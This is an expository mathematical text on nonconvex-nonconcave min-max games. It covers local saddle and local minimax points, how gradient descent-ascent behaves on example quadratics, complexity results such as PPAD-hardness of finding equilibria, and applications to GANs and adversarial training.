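The guarantees for repeated updates rely on a convex-concave payoff. Without one, the min-max and max-min values can differ, as in the earlier game with payment (x − y)² on the unit square. When they differ, no saddle point exists.

There is also no known fast way to tell whether a given game has a saddle point. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known ones. It stays NP-hard even if we ask only for a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than some fixed amount by switching. Researchers therefore usually look for solutions that hold only locally.

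### Three local substitutes

A *local saddle point* is a pair (x*, y*) that satisfies the saddle inequalities for every x and y within some positive distance of it. Neither player gains by a small move, though a large one might help. Local saddle points, like global ones, need not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Wherever both slopes are zero, the payoff is 1 or −1. If it is 1, the minimiser can lower it by a small move, and if it is −1, the maximiser can raise it the same way.

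A *first-order equilibrium* is a pair z* that satisfies the slope test from earlier, F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z. Equivalently, a step of projected gradient descent-ascent from z* ends at z*. If X and Y are compact and convex and the gradient is continuous, this step is a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a first-order equilibrium exists. But the condition is weak, because any pair with zero gradient satisfies it, even in the (x − y)² game, which has no solution.

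Jin and his co-authors proposed the *local minimax point*, which takes into account that the minimiser moves first. The pair (x*, y*) is one if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′),

where h(δ) is some distance that shrinks to zero with δ. When the minimiser moves slightly, the maximiser may now respond, but only with a nearby y′.

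Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, because the maximiser can respond by staying at y*. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) characterises local saddle points as "uniform" local minimax points. Every local minimax point in the interior of the allowed set is also a first-order equilibrium. The slope in y is zero because y* is a local maximum. If the slope in x were not zero, the minimiser could lower the payoff by moving x slightly, and no nearby reply would cancel the decrease, since y* was already the best choice nearby.

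### A game in which the order of play matters

Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, use the payoff

f(x, y) = −3x² − y² + 4xy = x² − (y − 2x)².

The payoff x² − (y − 2x)² has slopes −6x + 4y in x and 4x − 2y in y, which are both zero only at the origin. If the maximiser stays at y = 0, the payment is −3x², so the minimiser gains by moving either way and the origin is not a local saddle point. But a maximiser who sees x will answer with y = 2x, which raises the payment to φ(x) = x², so the minimiser's best choice is x = 0. The origin solves the game in which the minimiser moves first, and it is a local minimax point with h(δ) = 2δ.

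To compare the two orders of play, let x lie between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. A minimiser who goes first chooses 0 and pays 0. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser replies with whichever end of the interval is better, because f is concave in x. This gives

ψ(y) = 1 − (|y| + 2)²,

which is largest at y = 0, where it equals −3. The minimiser now receives 3 instead of breaking even. In a convex-concave game on the same sets, going second would bring no such advantage.

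Second derivatives distinguish the two kinds of local solution. With one variable per player, a point with zero slopes is a local saddle point if f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0, where the subscripts denote second derivatives. It is a local minimax point if

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0.

The last expression is the curvature the minimiser faces when the maximiser always plays the best nearby reply. In the example it is −6 + 16/2 = 2, although f_xx alone is −6.

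A global solution of the game in which the minimiser moves first need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues use the payoff 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the best replies are π and −π, and both give a payoff of 1. For any other x, one of these replies gives 1 + 0.2π|x|, so x = 0 is the minimiser's best choice. But the slope in x at (0, π) is 0.2π, so the minimiser would gain by reducing x if the maximiser stayed near π. The maximiser would actually switch to −π, but the local definition only covers replies near π, so (0, π) is not a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues also show that some games on compact sets have no local minimax point at all.

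### Which points attract gradient descent-ascent

On −3x² − y² + 4xy, gradient descent-ascent moves away from the origin from almost every starting point, whatever the step size η, because both eigenvalues of the update are 1 + 2η. On 3x² + y² + 4xy, both eigenvalues are 1 − 2η, so the players converge to the origin for small η. But when x = 0 the payoff is y², so the maximiser would gain by leaving the origin. The origin solves this second game only in the wrong order of play, with the maximiser moving first, since the minimiser then replies with x = −2y/3 and ψ(y) = −y²/3.

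| Payoff | First-order equilibrium at the origin? | Local saddle point? | Local minimax point? | Does gradient descent-ascent converge to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −3x² − y² + 4xy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3x² + y² + 4xy | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Slowing the minimiser down corrects both errors. Suppose the minimiser uses the step size η/τ and the maximiser uses η. For small η, the players converge to the origin if the Jacobian of F, with its first row divided by τ, has a positive trace and a positive determinant. The determinant is 4/τ for both payoffs. The trace is 2 − 6/τ for −3x² − y² + 4xy and 6/τ − 2 for 3x² + y² + 4xy. When τ is above 3, the players therefore converge to the origin under the first payoff, where it is a local minimax point, and move away from it under the second, where it is not.

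No single ratio works for every payoff. Jin and colleagues proved that as τ grows without limit, the points that attract the players are exactly the *strict* local minimax points, which satisfy the second-derivative test above. The exceptions are points where the maximiser's curvature is degenerate and the test is inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues' method, *Follow-the-Ridge*, does not need a large τ. Whenever the minimiser moves, the maximiser adds a correction that keeps the pair on the ridge of best replies. For −3x² − y² + 4xy the ridge is y = 2x, so the correction is twice the minimiser's step. The distance from the ridge then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η per step, and on the ridge x shrinks by the same factor. The method's stable points are local minimax points, provided the maximiser's matrix of second derivatives is invertible. Its drawback is that it needs those second derivatives,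 which take a lot of computation when there are many variables.

### The problems that drew attention to this case

Interest in these games grew after Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced *generative adversarial networks* (GANs) in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces artificial images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The minimiser chooses the generator's parameters, the maximiser chooses the discriminator's, and the payoff measures how well the discriminator does. In *adversarial training*, which Aleksander Madry and co-authors formulated as a min-max problem in 2017, the minimiser chooses a classifier and the maximiser chooses small changes to its inputs that cause mistakes. The payoffs in both problems are generally neither convex in x nor concave in y. Jin and colleagues point out that the minimiser moves first in the standard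 version of each.

Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) reported in *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?* that GANs still required extensive manual tuning and that diffusion models were largely replacing them. A common failure is *mode collapse*, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Following Goodfellow, the paper attributed this to finding a solution for the wrong order of play, as on 3x² + y² + 4xy. A generator that only has to fool one fixed discriminator can do so by repeating whichever image that discriminator rates most likely to be real.

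### How hard it is to find a local solution

In minimisation without convexity, projected gradient descent still finds a point that is stationary to within ε after at most order 1/ε² gradient evaluations. The natural counterpart in a game is a first-order equilibrium, which always exists on compact convex sets but can be much harder to find.

Complexity theorists classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist.

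- *PPAD* is based on a graph made of directed lines and loops, too large to write down. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. There must be one because every line has two ends, but following the line may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this one, including the search for approximate Brouwer fixed points.
- *PLS* is based on a graph in which every step improves a score. The task is to find a position with no improving step, which must exist because the score cannot improve forever.
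- *CLS* contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found fast algorithms for any of these three classes in general, or proved that none exist.

John Fearnley and co-authors proved in 2021 that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete. Such a point is also the end of a search that keeps lowering f. Gradient descent-ascent has fixed points too, but in general there is no function that its steps keep lowering.

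Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding an approximate first-order equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the players' constraints are linked, so that one player's choice limits the other's. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof. Take any vector field V and let

f(x, y) = (x − y) · V(x),

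with a linked constraint that keeps x and y close together. The slope in x is then nearly V(x), and minus the slope in y is exactly V(x). Any first-order equilibrium therefore nearly solves the variational inequality for V, which is PPAD-hard to solve even when V is linear. In that case f is only quadratic in x and linear in y.

Without the link, x and y need not stay close, and the argument fails. The question for separate constraints remained open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard when each player chooses a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Their payoff encodes a logic circuit. Each node has its own block of x's and block of y's, and its value is 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close. If every gate works correctly, the equilibrium gives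 a solution to a PPAD-hard circuit problem. If a gate fails, its two blocks must be close together, as though linked, and the equilibrium gives a solution to a PPAD-hard variational inequality embedded in the payoff.

Within months, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that any algorithm that learns about f only by evaluating it and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables d, even when 1/ε is only polynomial in d. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, and it holds even if the algorithm is allowed unlimited computation between evaluations.

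Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, then showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for simple payoffs, namely quadratics without squared terms in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a payoff is linear in each variable separately, but it contains products of two variables belonging to the same player, so it need not be convex-concave. It can also describe two opposing teams whose members share a payoff but each control only their own variable. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proved that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete even for two teams of two. No one yet knows whether a fast algorithm exists for each fixed level of accuracy.

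The table compares the number of evaluations needed to reach accuracy ε when the constraints are separate.

| Problem | Target | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave game | Saddle point | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Nonconvex minimisation | Stationary point | At most order 1/ε² |
| Game concave in y only | Local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General game | First-order equilibrium | Exponential in d or in 1/ε |

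These hardness proofs use a growing number of variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied games in which each player chooses a single number between 0 and 1. They proved that finding an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent is CLS-hard and that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case. Two more decimal places of accuracy therefore multiply this lower bound by ten, whereas a method polynomial in log(1/ε) would need far less extra work. Checking every point of a grid with spacing proportional to ε finds an approximate fixed point in order 1/ε² evaluations. Minimising a function of two variables to a stationary point is also CLS-hard, so the CLS-hardness result does not show that these small games are harder than minimisation.

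These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth payoff, but games that arise in practice may be easier.

### Ways out

One response is to let the players randomise. By Glicksberg's theorem, a continuous payoff on compact sets then has a saddle point, even if it is not convex-concave. For −3x² − y² + 4xy with the bounds above, suppose the minimiser tosses a fair coin to choose between x = −1 and x = 1. The expected payment is −3 − y², so the minimiser receives at least 3 on average whatever y is, and the maximiser can limit the loss to 3 by choosing y = 0. The value is therefore −3, and the order of play no longer matters. As in matching pennies, this works only if the result of the toss stays hidden, so it fails against an attacker who can inspect the classifier actually in use.

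Mixed strategies over a continuous range are also difficult to compute. Jin and colleagues show that if f does not change too quickly, the minimiser can come within ε of the mixed value by choosing at random from a list of N actions, where N grows roughly as d/ε² and d is the number of the maximiser's variables. To find the list, one solves a larger game in which the minimiser moves first and the payoff is the average of f over the list. This replaces an infinite-dimensional problem with a finite-dimensional one, but solving the finite-dimensional one globally is still NP-hard in general.

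A payoff that is concave in y but not convex in x is much easier to handle. The maximiser's problem is then concave, so the minimiser can find the maximiser's best reply and take a gradient step on φ(x), the maximum of the payoff over y. For the payoff −3x² − y² + 4xy, the best reply is y = 2x. The payoff's slope in x there is −6x + 8x = 2x, which is the slope of φ(x) = x², so gradient descent on φ converges to the origin. In general φ has several local minima, and the method may stop at a poor one.

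For these payoffs, finding a point where φ is nearly stationary is a different problem from finding an approximate first-order equilibrium. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) proved that the number of gradient evaluations needed depends on ε differently for the two problems. Earlier methods find an approximate first-order equilibrium with order ε^(−5/2) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Such guarantees require that each player's constraints not depend on the other player's choice. When the constraints link x and y, finding an approximate first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for payoffs that are linear in y, such as (x − y) · V(x).

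If f is not concave in y, other assumptions can replace concavity. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that finds an ε-stationary point in order 1/ε² iterations, the same rate as in minimisation. The method requires a compactness condition and a regularity condition near points where the maximiser's slope is almost zero. Without constraints, the regularity condition holds if the maximiser's matrix of second derivatives stays safely invertible there. These points need not be maxima, so the method may leave the maximiser at a minimum. *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (2025) instead uses a local Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which limits how flat the maximiser's problem can be near its optimum. A user may not be able to check such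 conditions for a large neural network.

### Can a first-order method find only local minimax points?

In minimisation, gradient descent from a random starting point almost never converges to a strict saddle. Chae and colleagues asked in 2023 whether any first-order method, one that uses only values and gradients of f, converges only to local minimax points. Gradient descent-ascent with a slow minimiser converges only to strict local minimax points, but it fails on f = xy, whose solution is not strict because f has no curvature in y. A version of extragradient with a slow minimiser can reach some non-strict local minimax points, but it may also stop at other points that satisfy the known second-derivative conditions and are not local minimax points.

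Second derivatives cannot settle every case. Near the origin, one of the test payoffs in Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, behaves like

x²/2 + xy + 50y⁴.

Its curvature in y is zero at the origin, as it would be if the last term were −50y⁴. But the maximiser gains by leaving, because f(0, y) is positive for small nonzero y. The authors therefore add a comparison of payoffs to each gradient step:

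1. The minimiser takes a small step, and the maximiser takes a larger one with a pull towards a slowly moving copy of y, which dampens cycling.
2. The algorithm picks a random point near the maximiser's new position and compares the payoffs at the two points.
3. The maximiser moves to the random point only if it pays more by at least a certain margin, which shrinks as the gradient does.
4. If the steps do not shrink quickly enough, the algorithm restarts with new settings, at first nearby and later from random points across the whole space.

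In 30 runs from starting points near the origin, two extragradient methods approached the origin. The new algorithm did the same when its comparisons were removed, but with them it approached a true local minimax point. The algorithm also needed its margin, because on the payoff xy a version without one accepted about half of the random moves and never settled at the solution.

Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer in November 2026, covering local minimax points that are *nondegenerate*, meaning that the full Hessian is invertible, and *calm*, meaning that the maximiser's reply never has to be more than a fixed multiple of the minimiser's move. The origin is calm for −x² + 2xy, where the reply y = x/2 restores the payment to zero. It is not calm for −x² + xy³, where the maximiser needs y = x^(1/3), so a move of 0.001 requires a reply of 0.1. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained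 minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) extends the definition of calm points to games with linked constraints.

The algorithm converges to any such point from close enough starting points. If the game has a calm local minimax point and the Hessian is invertible wherever the gradient is zero, the algorithm converges with probability one to a calm local minimax point from any starting point that is not stationary. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and random restarts could take extremely long to land near a solution when there are many variables. The cases of degenerate points and points that are not calm remain open.

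It is also unsettled whether local minimax points are the right target. Chae and colleagues question the definition because of payoffs like −x² + 2xy. If y must lie between −1 and 1, then φ(x) = 2|x| − x², which has a local minimum at 0 but is negative when |x| > 2, so a minimiser who can choose such an x would not choose the origin. They suggest an alternative that allows the maximiser to reply only in directions where f has curvature in y, which excludes this point. But it would also exclude the origin when y is unbounded, although φ is then infinite everywhere else.
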